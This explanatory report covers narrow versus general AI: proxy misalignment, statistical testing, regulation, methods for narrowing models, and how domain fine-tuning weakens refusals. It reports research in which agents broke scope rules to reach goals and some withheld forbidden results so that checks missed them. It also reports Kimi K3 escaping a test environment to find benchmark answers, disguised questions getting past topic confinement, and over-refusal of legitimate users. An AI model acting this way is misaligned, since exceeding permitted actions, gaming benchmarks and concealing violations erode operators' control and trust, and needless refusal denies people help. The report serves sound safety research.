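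But the narrowness of the task helped people find and repair the flaw. The algorithm had one output and one stated purpose, so researchers could compare its scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%.

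Social-media feeds are harder to repair because their users disagree about what a good feed contains. A feed-ranking algorithm has the narrow job of choosing the order in which a user sees posts. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm did this by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. It followed what Gabriel calls revealed preferences.

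Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether users wanted the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts in the personalised feed, and they also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read all these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

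Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices just 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts in the chronological feed, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much ratings typically vary. They rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political posts. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding by its own measure.

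Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten posts each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, and its political posts were less partisan and less hostile. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

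*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what people value and what the feed promotes. The study covered 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. It used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values participants said they held. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between participants' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to promote values they cared about less.

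The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, Democrats especially, reply to posts they disagree with, which leads the algorithm to show them more of those posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally. If it is right, much of the mismatch comes from the weights X chose for different kinds of engagement.

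Milli and colleagues point out that advertising-funded platforms want people to stay longer, so the company may have chosen its proxies well for its own purposes. Narrowing the task would not change whose intentions those proxies represent.

A broad domain can also have a clear goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want. Mathematics is a far broader domain than choosing patients for one hospital programme. Being able to check success directly seems to matter more than the size of the domain.

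### How many trials a developer needs

Suppose that developers do have a reliable way to tell success from failure. They still have to run enough trials. If a model fails at a rate $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level is the one that satisfies

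$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%. If the model fails once, the stricter claim needs about 4,700 trials. Running this many trials is manageable for a model that sorts invoices or answers one kind of legal question, as long as someone can mark the answers.

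Now suppose a general-purpose model serves 1,000 domains, and its developer wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% in every one of them. Running 3,000 trials per domain is not enough, because each test would have a 5% chance of passing a model with a failure rate of 0.1%. If the model had that failure rate in every domain, it would pass about 50 of the 1,000 tests. To keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5%, the developer can allow only a 0.005% risk in each test. The number 3 in the formula then becomes $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$, so each domain needs about 9,900 trials, and the whole model needs 9.9 million.

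This is a weaker argument for narrow models than it looks, because most of the saving in trials comes from promising less. A company that sold 1,000 separate specialised models and wanted the same joint assurance would also need 9.9 million trials, and would then have to deal with failures that arise only when the tested models are combined. Specialisation reduces the burden for an operator that needs only one of the 1,000 domains.

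The developer of a general model could instead draw 3,000 requests at random from everything people ask. If the model handled all of them correctly, its average failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. But it could still fail every time in one domain. If one request in 1,000 concerns drug interactions, the sample would typically contain only about three such requests, and there is a 5% chance that it would contain none. The developer of a specialised pharmacy model would test it on thousands of them.

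The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Three thousand contracts based on one template are closer to a single trial repeated many times, and a model could pass all of them because of a feature of the template. Narrow domains may be especially prone to this problem because their documents often come from a few sources. Finally, the calculation counts all failures equally. A 0.1% failure rate may be excellent for sorting invoices but unacceptable for setting drug doses.

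### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule applies only if later use resembles the test, because a model's failure rate can change when the cases do. A model that reviews a firm's British contracts may become unreliable when the firm opens an office in Texas, even though nobody has changed the model.

An opponent can seek out the situations that a program handles worst. Go programs provide the clearest case, because their goal is exact and they have played millions of games. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it.

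The most effective attack exploited a weakness in how KataGo handled stones arranged in a ring. The attacker led KataGo to surround a group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

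Ordinary games would hardly ever have revealed this weakness. If such a position arose by chance once in a million games, a developer would need about three million games without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than that. Even then, the estimate would not apply to an opponent who could produce the position every time. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this type, but researchers found new attacks that beat the improved versions.

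A blind spot in a Go-playing model can only lose it a game. The same weakness would matter more in a specialised model that screens insurance claims, because people would have a reason to search for it. Fewer people have a reason to exploit a model that summarises a firm's own meeting notes, so its operator learns more from ordinary testing.

Operators of narrow systems can also keep inputs close to those used in testing. If a contract model has passed tests on English-language leases, its operator can reject documents in other languages and send unusual leases to a lawyer. The operator of a general chatbot can't restrict inputs this way without making the product much less useful. These restrictions don't stop someone who hides an attack in a normal-looking lease, just as KataGo's opponents attacked it with legal moves.

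### Testing against a collection of requirements

Counting failures doesn't show whether developers are testing for the right thing. The health-risk algorithm could have passed any number of tests of how well it predicted cost. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to address this with Aligned-PAC learning, a framework they published in October 2026. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of when success on some examples carries over to new ones. They extend the theory to cover new requirements as well.

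Developers write a large collection of requirements instead of one proxy. Each requirement is a triple $(\ell, \mathcal{D}, \tau)$, where $\ell$ is a loss function, $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of examples, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another might measure how often it collides when the road contains a hazard.

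The thresholds matter because of how averages work. Hazards are rare, so a car that imitates people slightly better on wide, empty roads can improve its average score even if it has become worse at avoiding collisions. In Aligned-PAC, once the car meets the threshold for ordinary driving, further improvement there earns it nothing. The aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises

$$\Pr\left[\,\bar{\ell}(h) > \tau\,\right],$$

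where $\bar{\ell}(h)$ is the model's average loss on examples from $\mathcal{D}$. This is the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the full collection. Developers train the model on some of the requirements, then test it on others that it has never encountered. A model that has merely learned to satisfy its training requirements should do badly on the new ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing this takes. The developer first fixes the model, then draws $n$ new requirements and $k$ new examples for each, and accepts the model only if it meets every threshold on those examples. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to catch any model that violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$. Such a model will pass with probability at most $\delta$ if

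$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 5%, the developer needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. The calculation closely resembles the 3/n rule. Thirty-five examples are enough to reveal a serious violation at least half the time, so the developer needs about $6/\varepsilon$ requirements, rather than the roughly $3/\varepsilon$ needed if detection were perfect.

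Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements takes more testing than deciding whether to accept or reject it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average squared violation over the whole collection minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate it within $\varepsilon$, a developer needs a number of requirements and examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as much testing. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

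These formulas don't depend on the number of domains. With 600 requirements each, a general-purpose model could receive the same certificate as a narrow one, if someone could write a collection that represented everything people want from the general-purpose model. But with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a model could seriously violate ten requirements in every thousand, and those ten might all concern medicine. A narrow task helps mainly because its developers have a better chance of listing what matters and giving each item a sensible weight.

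The framework relies on people to choose requirements that cover the task. If every requirement for the health-risk algorithm had been about predicting cost, the algorithm would have been certified after 600 successes despite its flaw. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a list with many near-duplicate requirements could leave important parts of a task unspecified. They suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements and search for missing ones, but acknowledge that the agent and the model it tests might share blind spots.

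It is also unknown how many requirements a developer must train on before success carries over to the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method called proxy-boosting, which repeatedly trains a model, giving more weight to the requirements that earlier versions met worst. It then chooses at random among the resulting models each time someone uses the system. They prove that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, but only if some single model could meet almost all requirements with room to spare and every round of training goes well. The proof doesn't cover new requirements, so independent testing is still necessary. If developers change the model after seeing the results, they need fresh requirements for the next test or a calculation that allows for the change.

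### What a regulator can check

A stated purpose gives a regulator a starting point for judging a system that somebody else built. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares AI trained to predict a particular outcome with AI that has no specific task. For a task-specific system, an evaluator knows what the output should be and can define the inputs the system will receive. The developer can hold back some cases with known outcomes for testing, and a second evaluator who uses the same cases should get the same result.

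Task-specific systems also raise similar concerns in different fields. Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants can discriminate or give no explanation for its decisions, so one set of rules can cover all three. Colorado took this approach in a 2024 law that sets requirements for developers of high-risk systems across many domains.

A general-purpose model has no such shared purpose. It might put unsuitable content in a children's story, invent facts in a legal document or introduce a security flaw into a program. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues argue that the results often have little connection with performance at real work. Regulators who want rules for the model itself have to rely on properties such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure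 but often poor proxies for harm.

Some proposed laws do not distinguish between the two kinds of system. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI includes systems that generate content. The bill would require disclosure of who owns the datasets and which factors in the data produced an output. A bank could do this for a credit model with 20 inputs, but it is hard to see how a chatbot's developer could do so for billions of documents.

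Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general-purpose after fine-tuning, even for a prediction task. The advantages of task-specific evaluation therefore don't automatically apply to a legal assistant built on a chatbot's model. But they also recommend that regulators focus on uses and impacts instead of technical properties. A regulator could therefore test the assistant on a sample of the contracts it handles, whichever model it is built on. The test would show how the assistant performs in that use, but not what the model could do if someone got around its restrictions.

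Even for a system built for one task, a test that is easy to run can measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues note that evaluation of such systems naturally mirrors their training, because evaluators reuse the same data and measure the same outcome. The health-risk algorithm would have passed a test of this kind, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing its scores with the purpose of the programme. They could do this because they had the scores and medical records, which outside researchers rarely get for commercial software. A regulator that wanted to repeat their work would need the legal power to obtain such data, and a statement of purpose that mentioned patients' health.

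## How a capable model can be made narrow

How much a specialised model can do outside its job depends on how its developer made it narrow. The developer can keep unwanted abilities from forming, try to remove them from a finished model, or leave them in place and restrict how people use the model. The first approach usually costs more because it means training a model from the beginning, but the result tends to be harder to undo.

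### Training on narrow data alone

A developer can train a randomly initialised network only on examples from the chosen domain. The resulting model is as narrow as its data, but some narrow skills depend on simpler ones that the data may not teach separately.

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle, compositional multitask sparse parity, to show how badly this can go. Each input is a row of ones and zeros. The digits at the start are switches, each covering a few fixed positions in the rest of the row. The network has to work out whether the positions covered by the active switches contain an odd or even number of ones.

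Suppose there are two switches, A and B, followed by four digits. A covers the first and third digits, and B covers the second and fourth. The task is to determine whether the digits covered by the switches that are on contain an odd or even number of ones. If the digits are 1101 and only A is on, the relevant digits are 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". If only B is on, they are 1 and 1, so the answer is "even". With both on, all four digits count and contain three ones, so the answer is "odd". A network that had already solved the two simpler problems could get this answer by combining their answers, because an odd number plus an even number is odd.

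The real experiment used four switches and 64 digits, with four digit positions assigned to each switch. In the hard subtask all four switches are on, so the answer depends on 16 positions, and the network has to learn which ones. There are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. A network that uses only 15 of the right ones still does no better than a coin toss, so it gets almost no signal during training that it is getting closer.

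When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on the hard subtask alone, 0 of 40 learned it within two billion examples. When they included the four subtasks with a single switch on, 27 of 40 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. The single-switch subtasks are far easier because each requires finding only four positions, with about 635,000 possibilities. The researchers suggest that the network's first hidden layer solves these simple subtasks and the second combines the results. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and learning was much slower.

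Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived, and it is unclear how many real tasks depend so strongly on simpler ones. Language may be one source of such dependence. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a pretrained language model keep one domain and forget everything else. As a check, the researchers trained a model with random weights on the data they had used to preserve the domain. The model never acquired basic language and scored nearly 0%. That dataset was probably much smaller than one a developer would gather to train a language model from scratch, so the result doesn't rule out building a narrow model that way. It does suggest that a few thousand legal questions, say, can't also teach a model basic language.

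### Distillation and pruning

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can first obtain a general model and then move the skill into a smaller one. In distillation, a large "teacher" model processes examples from the chosen domain, and a new "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. Training reduces the quantity

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

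where $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability for output $y$ and $q(y)$ is the student's. It is zero when the two agree. These probabilities contain more information than a single correct answer. If the teacher gives an untidy 4 a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 9% chance of being a 9, the student also learns that the two digits look alike. The student sees only the chosen domain, but if it starts from random weights it may face the same difficulty with missing simpler skills.

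Pruning narrows a general model by deleting the parts that matter least for the chosen task. This is difficult when skills share neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. A network usually has to represent more features than it has neurons. According to a common hypothesis, it does this by storing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Ordinary training doesn't reward the network for keeping skills separate, so deleting one neuron may weaken several skills without eliminating any.

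Michaud and colleagues found skills tangled together in small networks when they tried to preserve a network's skill at the hardest subtask in one family of parity subtasks while removing its skill at the hardest subtask in another. How tangled the two skills were depended heavily on each network's random initial weights, and in some networks aggressive pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill.

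They got better results by preparing the network before they pruned it. For 10,000 steps, they trained it only on the wanted subtask and added a penalty that encourages whole neurons to fall silent, a technique known as group sparsity. Training then minimised

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the error on the wanted subtask, $g$ is one neuron, the $\theta_i$ are the weights going into and out of it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, adds 5 to the sum. The pull towards zero stays equally strong as a neuron's weights shrink, so the weights of a neuron that contributes little to the wanted subtask tend to reach zero. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

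They next compared ways of building small networks for a more natural task, recognising handwritten even digits. They started with a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that identified all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and each small network had to reach 97%. For a given size, both group-sparsity pruning and plain pruning followed by retraining needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning reliably met the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

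For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next piece of text in Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and retrained what remained on Python. They also trained new networks from scratch and distilled others from an eight-billion-parameter Llama. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning did much better than the other two methods. The pruned model had the advantage of Meta's pretraining, while the distilled models started with random weights. Earlier research found that pretraining a model before distilling into it can substantially improve the results. The comparison is therefore most useful to someone who already has a general model and wants to make a small coding model cheaply.

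The comparison is less informative for someone who wants a model without dangerous knowledge, because it used plain pruning, which had often left unwanted skills behind in the small networks. Group sparsity made Llama easier to prune, but it slightly worsened the model's predictions, and plain pruning with retraining was more efficient overall. The researchers therefore chose plain pruning.

Michaud and colleagues also found that after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Llama apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons to preserve, or at least none that their importance estimate could find. Pruning made the model smaller and retraining restored its Python skills, but neither step specifically targeted what it knew about chemistry or hacking. The researchers acknowledge that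 they did not test the pruned digit and language models outside their narrow domains, so it isn't known how much else these models forgot. They add that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

Whether developers will ever be able to extract one skill cleanly from a general model may depend on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues consider two possibilities. If a general model's intelligence is a large collection of task-specific mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to transfer only the relevant ones and lose little. If it comes from a single general algorithm, it may be impossible to build a narrow model that matches a general one in the narrow model's own domain.

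### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows which ability is unwanted can leave the relevant text out of pretraining. The model still trains on everything else in the usual collection, so it stays general except for a gap in that subject. Filtering therefore narrows a model much less than training it on a single domain would, but it directly addresses the worry about dangerous abilities.

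Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to create a model that knew biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous abilities. They compared two ways to filter the training data. Document filtering drops any page that a classifier judges to be medical. Token filtering hides only the individual words or parts of words that are medical. The classifier has to use context because "virus", for example, may belong to medicine or to computer security.

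Token filtering is more precise than removing whole pages, which matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in English web pages. Removing every page with such a fragment would discard a lot of useful text.

The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One answered a health question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. It also became more effective as models grew. An ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth to match the largest document-filtered model.

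A possible drawback is that a model might need to understand a subject to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They think it only had to learn the difference between familiar and unfamiliar words. But it was worse at telling one medical field from another, so an operator would struggle to use this approach to allow questions about neurology but block those about infectious disease.

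*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers evidence at a larger scale and on a real danger. Researchers pretrained a model with 6.9 billion parameters without material related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing ability with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Rathi and Radford summarise the result as ten times more resistance than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

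This durability doesn't extend to every kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed at relatively low cost in specialised models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so the researchers withheld their weights and fine-tuning code. Filtering also can't control what information a model receives later. As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a model that never learned a dangerous fact may still use it if a search tool supplies it.

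The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Moonshot had found that the model's hacking ability was rising as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the text for mid-training, which follows the main pretraining, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

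To measure the effect of removing security material from the training data, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An agent had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model, trained without it, solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 that the version trained with the material had made.

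There are two likely reasons this worked so much less well than filtering out medicine. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was already in the weights. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find a subtle fault to fix it has most of what it needs to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay good at finding faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

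According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, K3.1 Pro did score below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7%. But K3.1 Pro is a general coding model that still solves four in five of these tasks, so it is hardly narrow with respect to hacking.

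### Unlearning

Pretraining a large model again is extremely expensive, so many researchers try to remove knowledge from a finished one. They typically start with a "forget set" of examples from the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of examples the model should still handle, then fine-tune the model to get worse on the forget set and stay good on the retain set.

Under a strict definition, unlearning succeeds if the model ends up practically the same as one trained without the forget set. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) concludes from this that if the forget set helped to produce a useful ability, the model should lose that ability too. Suppose that reading about security flaws had made a model better at debugging. A developer who removed its knowledge of the flaws but preserved all of its debugging skill might have a very good product, but wouldn't have achieved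 unlearning in the strict sense.

Many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than remove it. RMU, a widely used one, trains the model so that its internal signals become close to random noise for text on the unwanted subject but stay the same for other text. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their largest model, it appeared to know less about medicine than the filtered models. But they could restore its medical performance with about a thirteenth of the training text that the token-filtered model needed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites earlier studies in which knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a small amount of data, sometimes harmless data unrelated to what the model was meant to forget.

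Users of unlearning methods usually list what a model should forget, but in *Exclusive Unlearning* they list what it should keep. This suits a specialised model because nobody has to predict every dangerous subject. The model can then follow varied instructions within its domain but gets worse at harmless tasks outside it, as intended. The forgetting doesn't reliably survive later fine-tuning, so the researchers recommend the method only where nobody will train the model further. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers could meet that condition, but a company that publishes the weights could not.

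Some researchers are trying to combine the durability of early intervention with the methods of unlearning. Filtering discards unwanted text, and *DETER* (2026) examines whether developers could instead use that text during pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on the subject later.

### Confinement by instructions, tools and permissions

Most operators can't retrain a leading model, and many have no access to its weights. They confine it instead. The model keeps all its other abilities, so the important question is how well the confinement holds.

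The easiest way to narrow a capable model is with a system prompt that lists what it may and may not discuss. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to create 21 specialised assistants, including a bank's helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt described the assistant's role, gave examples of proper refusals and warned against attempts to get around the rules. The study then tested the assistants with questions within their scope, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. The table gives the English results for five of the models.

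| Model | Accepted questions within scope | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 stayed on topic quite reliably, but an operator who chose a cheaper or open model could get a product that strayed much more often. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the off-topic questions but also turned away about a third of the people it was supposed to help. Answering one off-topic question could also make a model more likely to answer others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53% right after it had answered a disguised one.

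When Lei and colleagues added a line after each user message telling the model to focus on its system prompt, Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised off-topic questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of the questions within its scope. The same line made Gemma-3, a Google model, reject most of the questions it should have answered. All the off-topic questions were harmless, so these figures don't measure how often a confined model would help with something dangerous. A confined model still has its other knowledge, since a bank's assistant couldn't answer a chemistry question without knowing the chemistry.

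Agents need limits on what they do as well as on what they discuss. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 jobs in security testing, where a client hires someone to look for weaknesses in its systems and specifies which parts are off limits. In one job, the agent has an ordinary account on a helpdesk website and must check whether that account can read a secret code in a restricted ticket. The instructions tell the agent not to change who owns a ticket, but the site has an internal function that would let it assign the ticket to itself and read the code.

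In every job, the agent could reach the goal only by breaking the rules, so the right response was to try the permitted routes and then stop. Eight models did this in 34.4% to 86.7% of their runs. Trinity Large Thinking had the highest rate, but it completed only 12.2% of the jobs even with no rules in force, so it may often have been too weak to get close to breaking a rule. More capable models didn't always show less restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the unrestricted jobs and kept to the rules in 70% of restricted runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1% and kept to the rules in only 34.4%.

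These violation rates are probably higher than an operator would see in normal use, where there is often a permitted way to finish the job. The AI judge that reviewed the runs also tended to flag too many violations. Still, in 46 runs an agent obtained the secret code by a forbidden action and then didn't hand it in, so an operator who checked only the final result would have missed the violation. Writing the rules as a formal contract instead of a casual note made no consistent difference. Caldwell and colleagues advise operators not to rely on wording in place of technical containment and monitoring.

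If the helpdesk had blocked that account from reassigning tickets, it wouldn't have mattered whether the agent followed the instruction. An operator can also leave out tools the job doesn't need, or have a separate program check each action before it happens. *ScopeBench* could measure how much such controls help and how much useful work they prevent, but its first round compared only models.

Permissions work best when a job needs few of them. A model that sorts invoices can do without internet access, but a research assistant can't, and with a search tool it can look up much of what a developer filtered out of its training data. Tool permissions also don't restrict what a model writes in its answers. Agents other than OpenAI's have also got past technical barriers. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped from a test environment and gone online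 to find a benchmark's answers.

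## What fine-tuning for a domain does to a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning a general model for one domain can weaken the safeguards it has already learned, such as refusing harmful requests, even if every new example is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first reported the problem in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They found that a small number of harmful examples could undo a chat model's refusals, which a developer might prevent by checking the data. But refusals also weakened after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, as Gan, Li and Luo recount in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), and removing harmful examples wouldn't have prevented that.

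### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse after pretraining, using example refusals and comparisons between better and worse answers. Fine-tuning for a domain then adjusts the model's weights again to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) considers fine-tuning datasets that contain no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 exam questions. Every example rewards the model for answering rather than declining. Any change to the model's weights that makes the correct answers more likely reduces the training loss, regardless of how it changes the model's response when someone asks how to poison a patient.

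Refusals are also easy to disturb because they often depend on the first few words of a response. A model predicts each word from the ones before it, so a response that opens with "The usual dose" instead of "I can't help" will probably continue as an answer rather than a refusal. Gan and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects these opening words.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 99% of harmful requests, or odds of 99 to 1. If fine-tuning makes answer-like openings ten times more likely relative to refusals, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1. The model then opens with an answer to about 9% of harmful requests, even if it recognises them as well as before.

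Fine-tuning for a domain seems to weaken the internal signal behind refusal without removing it. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2, an older Meta model, with a version fine-tuned on medical data. They calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average internal signal for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In the layer they examined, the medical version added about a quarter less of this signal than the original. That layer's own weights accounted for almost none of the loss, so the weakening must have come from earlier layers. The study examined only one pair of models, but it suggests that developers may be able to strengthen refusals again without teaching them from scratch.

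Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five models on grade-school maths word problems, which are about as harmless as training data can be, and then gave them 300 harmful instructions. The original models had complied with between 0.3% and 8.7% of the instructions. After the maths training, four complied with 11% to 14%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini complied with 29%. Four of the five also got worse at the maths itself. Phi-3.5-mini's score on new problems of the same kind, for example, fell from 86.7% to 65.8%. The paper's standard set-up makes 20 passes through the training data, which is a lot, so lighter training might do less damage.

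### Medical models and the models they came from

Medicine is a good test of whether specialising makes models safer, because several developers have published medical versions of open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a patient room, a list of 11 skills, such as picking up an object, and then one instruction. It could either send the robot commands or refuse.

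The 270 harmful instructions to the robot covered nine kinds of misconduct, including abusing patients, stealing medicines and delaying the response to an emergency. One was to ignore a sounding alarm, and another was to give a patient someone else's medication. An AI judge decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The models violated them 54.4% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

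Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. Seven of the 14 had a lower violation rate than their general counterpart. The medical models' average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size ($p = 0.451$). Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction.

How a developer fine-tunes a model may affect its safety more than the choice of domain. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, were consistently safer than their general counterparts. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe than theirs, although most of them were also built on those versions of Llama. Google's MedGemma was less safe than the original Gemma at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

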